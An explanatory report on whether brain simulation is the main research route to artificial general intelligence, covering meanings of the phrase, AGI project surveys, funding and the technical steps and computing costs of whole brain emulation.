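# Is brain simulation the main research route to artificial general intelligence?

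## What "simulating the brain" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains. Narrow AI does one kind of task. A system that only predicts how proteins fold is narrow, but *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) notes that it could have a huge economic impact "without approaching AGI". Researchers disagree about how to build AGI and pursue several routes, including brain simulation, each with its own method. A brain simulation is a running computer model of a brain's neurons and the connections between them, at any level of detail.

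Some critics think the field has its priorities wrong. They argue that most research towards AGI tries to simulate the human brain, that this is a "worst-case" path, and that better routes are neglected, meaning they get less effort than their chances of success warrant. "Worst-case" can mean either that simulation is the most laborious way to reach AGI or that it only sets a ceiling on how hard AGI can be. Different writers make these claims separately, and the combined argument is a reconstruction that seems to have no single source.

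People use "simulating the brain" to mean at least four things: copying the brain's structure, borrowing its algorithms, imitating human behaviour, and using human performance as a benchmark. How much research the claim covers depends on which of these count.

The ambiguity is as old as the term AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Gubrud used the brain as a standard for comparison and did not require systems to copy it. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper, for a book Ben Goertzel was editing. Goertzel and his co-editor defined AGI without mentioning the brain, as systems that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones they did not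 know about when they were built.

### Neurons, real and artificial

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When those signals push its voltage past a threshold, it sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses vary in strength, and some make the receiving neuron less likely to spike. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and a human about 86 billion, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of a technical report.

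A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It leaves out much of the state of the brain's network, which Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tags that cells attach to their proteins. Little of this is visible in the electron microscope images from which researchers usually trace connectomes. Yet such molecular details determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

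The artificial neuron is a much simpler thing. It descends from a model of 1943 in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated nerve cells as logical switches, and its modern form is one line of arithmetic:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are input numbers. Each weight w sets how much its input counts, the bias b shifts the total up or down, and f is a fixed function that turns the total into the output y. A common choice of f returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, with weights 0.8 and −0.4 and a bias of −0.1. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If x₂ rises to 2, the total becomes 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1 and the output is 0. The negative weight acts roughly like an inhibitory synapse. An artificial neural network chains together many of these units, and training adjusts the weights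 and biases until the outputs are good.

The formula does not include time. It maps a set of numbers to a number, whereas a real neuron receives inputs and emits spikes at particular moments. The formula also leaves out ion channels and receptors, and its weights normally stay fixed after training, while a living synapse can strengthen or weaken with use. Brain modelers can use more detailed units. An integrate-and-fire unit accumulates input over time and spikes at a threshold, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the ion channels that produce the spike.

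A model with crude units can still be a brain simulation. Some brain simulations also use fixed synaptic weights, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A better way to tell a brain simulation from an ordinary artificial neural network is that its wiring comes from data about a brain rather than from an engineer's design plus training.

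### Four uses of the phrase

In its most literal sense, simulating the brain means copying its structure. As a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley, Philip Shiu simulated the fruit fly's brain from its connectome, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) website. The most ambitious version is brain emulation, a simulation accurate enough to reproduce what the brain does, which is called whole brain emulation when it covers an entire brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an emulation must match the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, modeled at a chosen level of biophysical detail. They call a model that matches the outputs by whatever means only a "simulation". This distinction is narrower than the one most people have in mind, and it matters for the discussion of language models below.

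Borrowing algorithms from the brain, usually called brain-inspired AI, is a looser way of simulating it than emulation. A researcher builds an idea about how the brain works into a program, without reproducing any brain's wiring. For example, global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars devised to explain consciousness, holds that the brain's many specialised processes share information by broadcasting it through a common workspace. *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, in Scientific American, reports that AI researchers have been building electronic versions of this workspace in the hope of humanlike intelligence, without intending to make anything conscious. Unlike an emulation, such a program might work even if the theory behind it turned out to be wrong about brains.

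Imitating human behaviour does not require modelling the brain at all. The classic example is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, now known as the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, however it works internally. Turing treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because he allowed that a machine might think very differently from us.

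Some researchers measure AI against human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including working memory, reasoning and visual processing. Each counts for 10% of a score, and 100% means AGI. Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten categories and would place a system along the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They state that they measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. A system could reach the top of either scale without resembling a brain.

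Some researchers reject even this use of people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so modelling a definition of "general" intelligence on it is inconsistent. On this view, speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a clearer measure. This is a stronger objection to the word "general" than to comparing machines with people, which can be informative even if human cognition is not general.

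These uses are easy to confuse. Futurism quoted a panellist who complained that "we're too obsessed with how our brain works". That complaint is about copying the brain's structure or borrowing its algorithms, and someone could agree with it and still try to build AI that matches human performance. The same article quoted the Cornell AI researcher Bart Selman, who used human performance as the standard but expected AI to reach it before anyone had worked out how the brain operates in detail.

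### Wang's classification

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has sorted AI projects by which of five aspects of human intelligence they try to duplicate: structure, behaviour, capability, function or principle. The list appears in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) explains that the sorting matters because a definition of AI influences the path of the research.

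Wang makes the distinctions fairly exact by describing any agent, human or computer, with three sequences: its percepts P (inputs), its internal states S and its actions A. The kinds of project differ in which parts of the computer should resemble which parts of the human.

| What the project duplicates | What has to be similar in human and computer | Wang's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A, all three | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of a layer of cells in the neocortex |
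| Behaviour | P and A, with S left free | The Turing test; ChatGPT |
| Capability | The solution to a particular problem | IBM's Watson; AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| Function | The rule that turns one percept into one action | Soar, a framework that combines memory, learning and decision-making |
| Principle | The rule that turns a whole history of percepts into a whole history of actions | AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent; NARS, Wang's own reasoning system |

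The requirements become more abstract further down the table. A project that duplicates behaviour has to produce humanlike actions, while one that duplicates a principle only has to follow the same rule as a person in getting from experience to action. Its actions may be quite different from a person's because its experience is different.

Of the four uses of "simulating the brain", copying structure fits Wang's structure row and human imitation fits his behaviour row. The yardstick falls partly under capability and partly under function, since the tests pose particular problems but group them under functions such as memory and attention. Borrowed algorithms have no row, which makes some of Wang's placements awkward. He puts Hierarchical Temporal Memory under structure, although its makers describe it largely through general operating principles of the neocortex. He puts LIDA, which implements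 several psychological and neuroscience theories, under behaviour. Wang calls the classification rough and says that the page reflects his judgment.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes AGI that programmers design from the ground up, "neuromorphic" AGI based loosely on the principles of the human brain, and whole brain emulation, which starts from a scan of a particular person's brain. This scheme is better for distinguishing brain-inspired systems from copies of a brain, but worse for most other purposes because it puts language models, logical reasoners and game-playing programs in one group.

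Many people believe that an accurate simulation of the brain would also reproduce human behaviour, in which case it might not matter which aspect a project chose to simulate. Wang disagrees, arguing that behaviour also depends on a body and on experience. Brain emulation researchers already accept part of this, and the programme that Zanichelli and colleagues describe includes connecting the model to a simulated or robotic body. An emulation of a particular adult would presumably also have that person's memories stored in its synapses, so Wang's objection applies more strongly to a model of a generic brain than to the kind of emulation Eth has in mind.

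Wang also objects to copying the brain's structure, using an old comparison with flight. "To fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both reasonable engineering goals, but an engineer who confuses them will reject good designs because they don't look like birds. He adds that if intelligence required doing exactly what the brain does, AI would be an ill-conceived idea and people should talk about brain modelling instead.

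### One system, four answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is an artificial neural network. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further afterwards. Does it simulate the brain?

Artificial neural networks do not simulate the brain if simulating means copying its structure. Engineers choose a network's layout and training sets its weights, so the wiring does not come from measurements of a brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report's summary calls modern AI architectures "fundamentally different from brains", and Wang excludes artificial neural networks from his structure category because their builders use the brain as inspiration, not as the standard of success.

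If "simulating the brain" means borrowing its algorithms, the main research route does so to some extent. The units in artificial neural networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron, and learning by changing the strength of connections has a counterpart in the brain. Whether the resemblance goes much further is disputed.

On the behavioural meaning, the answer is mostly yes, at least for the first stage of training, where the model learns to continue text as its human writers did. Zanichelli and colleagues show how far this is from emulation with the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far less information than anyone would need to reconstruct the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas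 an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. In their terms the diary model is a simulation, but a neuroscientist who builds models out of neurons and synapses would hardly call it a brain simulation.

If "simulating the brain" means being measured against humans, the answer is again yes, but the reason has little to do with language models. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and the newer GPT-5 at 57%. They could have given the same tests to a program made only of handwritten rules, and it would have "simulated the brain" in the same sense.

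## How much AGI research aims at the brain

In 2012 the journal Nature asked four researchers whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. Two of them, Brooks and Hassabis, disagreed about both what AI researchers should do and what they were already doing.

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, thought the field had reached a dead end because researchers were modelling brains and computers on each other. In his account, this began in 1936, when Turing based his mathematical model of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. McCulloch and Pitts followed with their logical model of neurons, and neuroscientists then treated the brain as a computer. An engineer who now models a machine on that picture of the brain is partly copying a computer. Brooks also suspected that Turing's kind of computation describes animals poorly, because they keep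 responding to surroundings their own actions have changed.

Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London and already a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had nearly the opposite complaint. He thought AI researchers had "mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithmic ideas". He wanted them to learn from discoveries such as grid cells, which animals use for navigation, and the layers of cells that process vision, but he did not propose copying the brain's wiring. Such discoveries might suggest new algorithms, or show that an existing algorithm is a plausible part of general intelligence because the brain does something similar.

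The Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray thought that silicon was the right material for making machines more intelligent, but not for reproducing a human brain. He considered it naive to represent a synapse, which contains hundreds of different proteins, with a single line of code. He wrote that many people were still pursuing Turing's dream of building a brain, but that most software engineers "neither know nor care about anatomy or physiology".

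Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explained why engineers might reasonably use methods unlike the brain's. Signals in the brain are five or six orders of magnitude slower than those in a modern processor, and a computer has far more short-term memory. These differences favour methods that no brain could use. For example, Mobileye's pedestrian detector learned from millions of pictures, and the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated some 200 million moves a second. Shashua still expected AI to gain a great deal if researchers understood how cognitive tasks work at the level of algorithms.

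Hassabis described a field that mostly ignored the brain, and Bray's remark about software engineers and Shashua's examples suggest the same. Brooks thought researchers were too attached to the brain, but he was criticizing the concepts they used, and someone can think of the brain as a computer without trying to simulate it. None of the four offered any numbers.

### Critics of human imitation

Other critics object to building machines that behave like people or do what people do. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made an early version of this objection, aimed only at imitating humans, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They argued that passing for human is a bad goal for AI because it rewards a machine for fooling a judge, and a machine can be very useful without being able to fool anyone.

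Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at UC Berkeley, made a broader criticism in *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), objecting both to imitating humans and to judging AI by human ability. He used "human-imitative AI" for the old ambition of building a machine with humanlike intelligence. He contrasted it with tools that extend what people can do, such as search engines, and with large networks of data and machines that support activities such as transport and medicine. In his view, success at human-imitative AI was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving problems in those other areas.

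The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more worried about wages, and he objected to making human performance the target. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he argued that machines that do what workers do can replace them and reduce their bargaining power, while machines that do new things can make workers more valuable. He thought technologists, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to choose replacement.

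All three arguments would also apply to a program made of handwritten rules. They may support the view that too much AI research copies people, but not that most AGI research simulates the brain.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has produced the closest thing to a census of AGI research. Its first survey found 45 active projects in 2017, and its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

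Most of the increase came from better searching. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with suggestions from readers of the first survey. These additions turned up 26 of the 39 new projects. When the team recounted 2017 with the new information, they found at least 70 projects for that year too, so the field had hardly grown.

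The survey used only public material, found mainly through searches in English, and describes its total as a lower bound. It counted a project as active if the project had any visible update in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. The survey left out another 39 projects that claimed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues made two decisions that raise the share of projects that simulate the brain. They counted brain emulations as a type of AGI, because an emulation would be a computational entity with general intelligence, so they included brain simulation projects that never described themselves as AGI research. They also excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, unless the project explicitly said that it was trying to build AGI. There were too many deep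 learning projects to examine one by one, and they thought that if they included all of deep learning "it would dominate the results". If the share of brain simulation projects is still small after both decisions, the claim that most AGI research simulates the brain is hard to defend.

### A tally of the 72 projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded each project's institution, country, size, goals and attitude to safety, among other things, but not its technical approach. They also published a short description of every project. The counts below come from a rough classification of those descriptions made for this report, not from the survey itself.

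The strict count includes projects that build a working model of an actual brain. The loose count also includes projects whose designs draw on how the brain works. Neither count includes a project just because it has "brain" in its name or aims to produce humanlike intelligence.

| Classification | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | Blue Brain, Human Brain Project | 2 |
| Brain simulation, on the project's word alone | Prome | 1 |
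| Brain-inspired | Cerenaut Research, China Brain Project, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, Leabra, LIDA, Mindtrace, Optimizing Mind, Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, True Brain Computing, Whole Brain Architecture Initiative | 10 |
| Borderline | Animats, ANSNA, Brain Simulator II, Graphen, NDEYSS | 5 |
| Neither | All the others | 54 |

The strict count is 2 of 72 (about 3%), or 3 (about 4%) if one believes Prome, a small self-funded company that claimed to emulate an animal's brain and nervous system in software. The loose count is 13 (18%).

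A project's name is a poor guide to whether its design draws on the brain. Thirteen of the projects have "brain" in their names, but for six of these, nothing in the description suggests a brain-based design. For example, Olbrain makes software for robots, and AIBrain aims to automate reasoning. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, wants to build AGI by learning from the brain's overall architecture, not by emulating a whole brain as its name might suggest. Brain Simulator II is harder to classify. Its creator calls it a neural simulator, so it presumably simulates neurons, but nothing suggests that their wiring comes from a real brain.

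The other borderline cases are uncertain for different reasons. NDEYSS is a GitHub project whose creator hopes to copy human minds one day, but that is not yet the project's method. Graphen sells software to businesses and claims to be producing "full brain functions". ANSNA combines Pei Wang's logical reasoning system with several ideas from models of the brain, and Animats starts from animal intelligence.

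Some placements in the table are also debatable. LIDA follows global workspace theory, which is as much a theory of the mind as of the brain. Wang would class Hierarchical Temporal Memory as an attempt to copy the brain's structure, which would add one to the strict count. The survey's description of DeepMind does not mention the brain, but Hassabis's article is a good reason to add DeepMind to the loose count.

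Most of the projects do not aim at the brain, even under the broadest definition. Adding all five borderline projects to the loose count gives 18, a quarter of the total. Adding ACT-R, CLARION, Sigma and Soar, four cognitive architectures that model human thinking without modelling neurons, raises the count to 22. Including DeepMind makes it 23, still less than a third.

Counting projects gives a hobbyist the same weight as a large laboratory, though, and brain simulation looks much more important when projects are compared by size. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated only four AGI projects as large, meaning roughly 50 or more full-time staff. Two of them, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were simulating brains, and the other two were DeepMind and OpenAI.

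The share of people working on brain simulation can be roughly estimated from the survey's size bands, which put 30 projects at about 5 staff or fewer, 23 at 5 to 15, 13 at 15 to 30 and 2 at 30 to 50. If each of these projects was in the middle of its band and the four larger ones had 100 people each, the total is about 1,080 people. The two large brain simulation projects account for 200 of them, or 19%. If the larger projects had 200 people each, the share rises to 27%. These estimates are rough because the bands also reflect things like funding and publications, and the Human Brain Project alone listed 140 participating institutions. They suggest that a substantial minority of the people in the surveyed projects work on brain simulation, but the survey leaves out most of deep learning.

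It is also doubtful whether the two big simulations were aiming at AGI. Blue Brain set out to reconstruct and simulate the mouse brain, and its leaders hoped that understanding the brain would help medicine, computing and robotics. The Human Brain Project wanted to study diseases, understand cognition and reduce the need for animal experiments. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded two other large research programmes, the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and Brain/MINDS in Japan, because they were doing basic neuroscience. Applying the same test to Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project might exclude them too, which would leave Prome as the only brain simulation on the list.

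### The end of the two big simulations

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL, and they shared a research strategy, so they were not independent signs of enthusiasm for simulation. Blue Brain began in 2005. The Human Brain Project followed in 2013, when the European Commission backed it with a planned $1 billion over ten years, partly in the hope that simulating the brain would help revive the European economy. After sustained criticism, the Human Brain Project was reorganised and Markram lost the leadership.

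The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. By then it had become a broad neuroscience programme with simulation as one part among several, so only some of that money went to simulating brains. The project left behind EBRAINS, a set of shared databases and computing tools for neuroscientists. Blue Brain, funded mainly by the Swiss government, closed at the end of 2024, though some of its work continues at the Open Brain Institute, a nonprofit.

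No single project of that size has replaced them. Neuroscience funders now provide most of the money that brain simulation depends on, and much of it pays for mapping brains rather than running models of them. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million over five years to a programme for mapping the connections in mammalian brains. Such maps are essential for brain emulation, but the agency's purpose is to understand brains and treat their disorders, so its grants should not be counted as AGI research.

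### China's brain-inspired programmes

China is the best place to look for a large public effort to build AI using research on the brain. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on Chinese-language sources and reports work on general AI in three broad areas: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired research, and brain-computer interfaces. The Chinese government had named all three in its 2017 national AI plan.

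Hannas and colleagues state that computing-heavy, data-heavy methods receive most of the resources and attention, both in China and globally. They describe ten leading institutions in mainstream AI and ten in brain-inspired research, but these equal numbers reflect how they arranged their examples and don't measure the relative size of the two areas.

Brain-inspired work is still considerable. One centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences coordinates 39 research institutions and studies subjects including the connections of whole brains. In 2018 it set up a "brain intelligence" park under the Shanghai city government with a budget of $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI, more than Europe had planned to spend on the Human Brain Project. Researchers there use cloned monkeys so that differences between individual animals do not affect their results. Hannas and colleagues do not say how many years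 the budget covers, so the figure is hard to compare with annual spending elsewhere.

It is also hard to tell how much of this is brain simulation, because Chinese researchers use "brain-inspired" very freely. Hannas and colleagues distinguish three uses of the term:

- Researchers run accurate mathematical descriptions of real brain processes on a computer.
- Researchers simulate thinking with ordinary algorithms and then point out similarities to the brain.
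- Researchers call any artificial intelligence brain-inspired, because the original intelligence came from brains.

Only work of the first kind comes close to brain simulation. The ten brain-inspired institutions include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose best-known product is Wudao 2.0, a large model trained on text and images. Hannas and colleagues compare it to OpenAI's GPT-3. If building such a model counts as simulating the brain, then so does nearly everything the large AI companies do.

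The Chinese evidence does show that the tally is incomplete. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only five projects based in China, two of them brain-inspired, and rated the China Brain Project as small. Adding all ten of the brain-inspired institutions to their list, and none of the mainstream ones, would raise the loose count to 23 of 82, or 28%. This exaggerates how many were missing, because some of the ten belong to the same academy as projects already on the list.

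Interest in the approach has continued since language models became prominent. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), Hannas, Chang and others report that China invests in these models while also pursuing alternatives, including explicitly brain-inspired ones. In the United States and Europe, by contrast, they think private companies' focus on language models has overshadowed other approaches. If they are right, the main route at Western companies is language models rather than brain simulation.

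### The leading companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are three of the companies most openly trying to build AGI. Their main systems are all large language models, often trained on images and other material as well as text. Later training partly uses reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good outcomes. None of these systems is wired to copy a brain. Hassabis, who complained in 2012 that AI researchers were ignoring neuroscience, now runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, one of these systems.

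The scale of investment was already shifting in 2019, when Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI, explicitly to develop AGI, as Fitzgerald and colleagues note. Europe had planned to spend as much on the Human Brain Project over a decade.

The sums have since become much larger. The biggest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new equipment and buildings, much of it for data centres. Not all of this spending is for AGI research, because the companies also use data centres to run finished AI products for customers, rent computing power to other businesses, and handle ordinary work such as storing email. They do not publish a figure for AGI research, and they would probably disagree about what to include in it.

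A rough figure is enough for the comparison with brain simulation. If only 1% of $300 billion went to AGI research, that would be $3 billion a year. The Human Brain Project's original plan averaged $100 million a year, and much of that was for neuroscience with no connection to AI. Brain simulation could receive several times its peak funding and still be a small part of the total.

### A verdict for each meaning

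This section gives one answer for each meaning of "simulating the brain". Project counts come from the 2020 tally, and funding is as of late 2026.

| Meaning | Most projects? | Most money? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the brain's structure | No: 2 or 3 of 72 | No, by a wide margin |
| Borrowing the brain's algorithms | No: about 13 of 72 | No, unless every artificial neural network counts |
| Imitating human behaviour | Probably not in 2020 | Yes, at least for the first stage of training |
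| Using humans as the yardstick | Probably, though nobody has counted | Probably |

If brain simulation means copying the brain's structure, it is not the main research route to artificial general intelligence. It was not the main route in 2020 either, even though the two biggest simulation projects were still running and the survey's rules favoured them, and the case for it has weakened since they closed.

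Whether research that borrows algorithms from the brain counts as brain simulation depends on how much borrowing is required. Engineers design and train most deep learning systems with little reference to neuroscience, and a critic who thinks AI researchers should stop studying the brain would find little to object to in that work. Most of the money goes to simulating the brain only if the term is stretched to cover all deep learning, on the grounds that the artificial neuron was inspired by the biological one.

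The critics' case is strongest on human imitation. Few of the 72 projects described themselves as trying to reproduce human behaviour. The clearest exception was Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company that wanted to build robots indistinguishable from people. But the companies that now receive most of the money begin by training their models to continue human writing. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues had already described the majority approach as taking cues from human behaviour and creating algorithms that emulate it. Later training can move a model away from imitation, so imitation describes how these systems begin better than everything they learn to do.

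The human yardstick is probably the most common of the four, because many researchers define AGI by comparison with people, whatever their methods.

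## How a brain simulation is built, and how far the work has come

Few AGI researchers try to copy the brain's structure, but those who do have an unusually definite plan. Sandberg and Bostrom described it in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008): scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) described much the same steps but put more weight on recording the living brain. Researchers have gone through all the steps, with many shortcuts, for the roundworm and the fruit fly, but nobody has done so for a whole mammalian brain.

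### From tissue to wiring map

Researchers scan a dead brain by preserving it with chemicals, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photographing each slice in greyscale with an electron microscope. The images have to be very sharp because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be 50 nanometres across or less. Most experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought that each pixel should cover about 5 by 5 nanometres, in slices 50 nanometres thick. An axon that ran straight through one millimetre of such slices would appear in 20,000 of them, and researchers could lose track of it if a few slices in a row were damaged.

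The other difficulty is size. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in five years at the same rate would take about 60,000 microscopes.

A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, which can enlarge it up to 20 times, so that the light microscope can show the synapses. One team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way in 6.5 hours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A whole cubic millimetre would take the same microscope about nine months. Expanded tissue can also carry fluorescent labels for particular proteins, which electron microscope images mostly lack.

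Software then lines up the images, follows the outline of each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. The result is a connectome, which also records how many synapses join each pair of neurons. Sometimes the software breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two neurons into one, so people have to check its output.

This proofreading has been the slowest part. In 2018 researchers needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct one fly neuron. FlyWire, the project that mapped the whole brain of an adult female fly, cut the proofreading to about 19 minutes per neuron, but still needed 33 person-years of it. Mouse neurons are much bigger, and Schons reports that proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. At that rate the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 1.4 million person-years. The true figure would be lower, because most of those neurons are in the cerebellum and many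 are tiny, but the work would still require more people than anyone could hire.

Automation may solve this problem. Google Research's PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons, rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape, and Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The nonprofit E11 Bio instead makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a random subset of 18 marker proteins. This allows about 260,000 combinations, so that software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell.

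### What the wiring map leaves out

A perfect connectome would still not be a working model, because electron microscope images give only indirect evidence of how strong a synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits its target, and how readily the target fires. Modellers often estimate the strength of the connection between two neurons by counting the synapses between them, and use a neuron's appearance to predict which chemical it releases.

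In an experiment on the worm *C. elegans*, a team activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Biologists have mapped this nervous system more often than any other, so a better map would probably not have removed the discrepancy. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, a kind of signalling chemical, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

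Learning is also hard to simulate because a connectome records a single moment. It may show that a synapse is large, but not what would make it grow or shrink. Researchers have to watch synapses change in living tissue to find the rules that govern those changes. A model without those rules might reproduce an animal's existing behavior, but it could not learn anything new.

In principle, researchers could work out much of the missing information by recording every neuron in a living brain and adjusting the model until it produced the same activity. They would have to record the brain before scanning it, because the scan destroys the tissue. But nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. The best results so far are about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the brain of a transparent larval zebrafish. In a mouse, researchers have recorded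 up to a million neurons near the surface, twice a second. Schons's target for capturing the fastest firing is 200 measurements per second from each neuron, or 14 billion per second for the whole mouse brain, compared with about 2 million per second in the mouse recording.

A model may also fit recordings of brain activity for the wrong reasons, because different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties can produce almost the same activity. Experiments in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off are a much better test, since a wrongly wired model is less likely to predict their results.

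### Giving each neuron an equation

The simplest model in common use for spiking neurons is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

V is the neuron's voltage, I(t) is the input current at time t, and R is the electrical resistance of the cell's membrane. Without input, V returns to its resting value V_rest at a speed set by τ. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V.

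Suppose the resting and reset voltages are −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and τ is 20 milliseconds. With a constant input of R·I = 10 millivolts, the voltage rises toward −55 and never reaches the threshold, so the neuron doesn't fire. If R·I is 20 millivolts, the voltage rises toward −45 and crosses the threshold after about 28 milliseconds. It then resets and starts rising again, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second.

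To run a network, the computer repeats this calculation for every neuron in short time steps, often of a millisecond or less. Whenever a neuron fires, the program uses the wiring map to find the neurons it connects to and adds a positive or negative amount to each one's input, based on the estimated strength of the synapse.

In the integrate-and-fire model the spike is a rule that the programmer adds by hand. The Hodgkin–Huxley model produces it from the behaviour of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. The current through the sodium channels, for example, is

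I_Na = g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na)

Here g_Na is the conductance when all the sodium channels are open, m³h is the fraction that are open, and E_Na is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing. Both m and h change over time, each according to its own equation, and the potassium channels need another equation. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further, until the sodium channels shut and potassium channels bring the voltage back down.

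Both models can treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into many short segments and solves the equations for each, so that a signal can fade or combine with others as it travels along a branch. This is more realistic, but only if the modeller knows where each type of channel is. Schons notes that even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and that a detailed one often has millions. Where measurements are missing, modellers have to guess, borrow values from other species or tune the numbers until the output looks right. A detailed model with badly chosen numbers could easily be less accurate than a crude one.

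The last step is to test the model. Researchers compare its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, switch off simulated neurons to see whether the effect matches the result of the same experiment in an animal, or connect the model to a simulated body and watch what it does.

### The computing estimate

A simple estimate of the computing power needed to run a human brain multiplies four numbers: neurons, synapses per neuron, spikes per second, and arithmetic operations per spike at each synapse. An arithmetic operation is a FLOP. With 86 billion neurons, 7,000 synapses each, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per synaptic event, this gives

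86 × 10⁹ × 7,000 × 1 × 10 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

The fastest supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second. The firing rate is one of the uncertain numbers in the estimate. An average of about 4 spikes per second, as assumed in studies of the energy supply to rodent cortex, would raise the total to 2.4 × 10¹⁶, still well below what those machines can do.

The level of detail matters far more. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of emulation, and the table shows seven of them. From level 4 down the table, each level includes the detail of the levels above it.

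| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP per second | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
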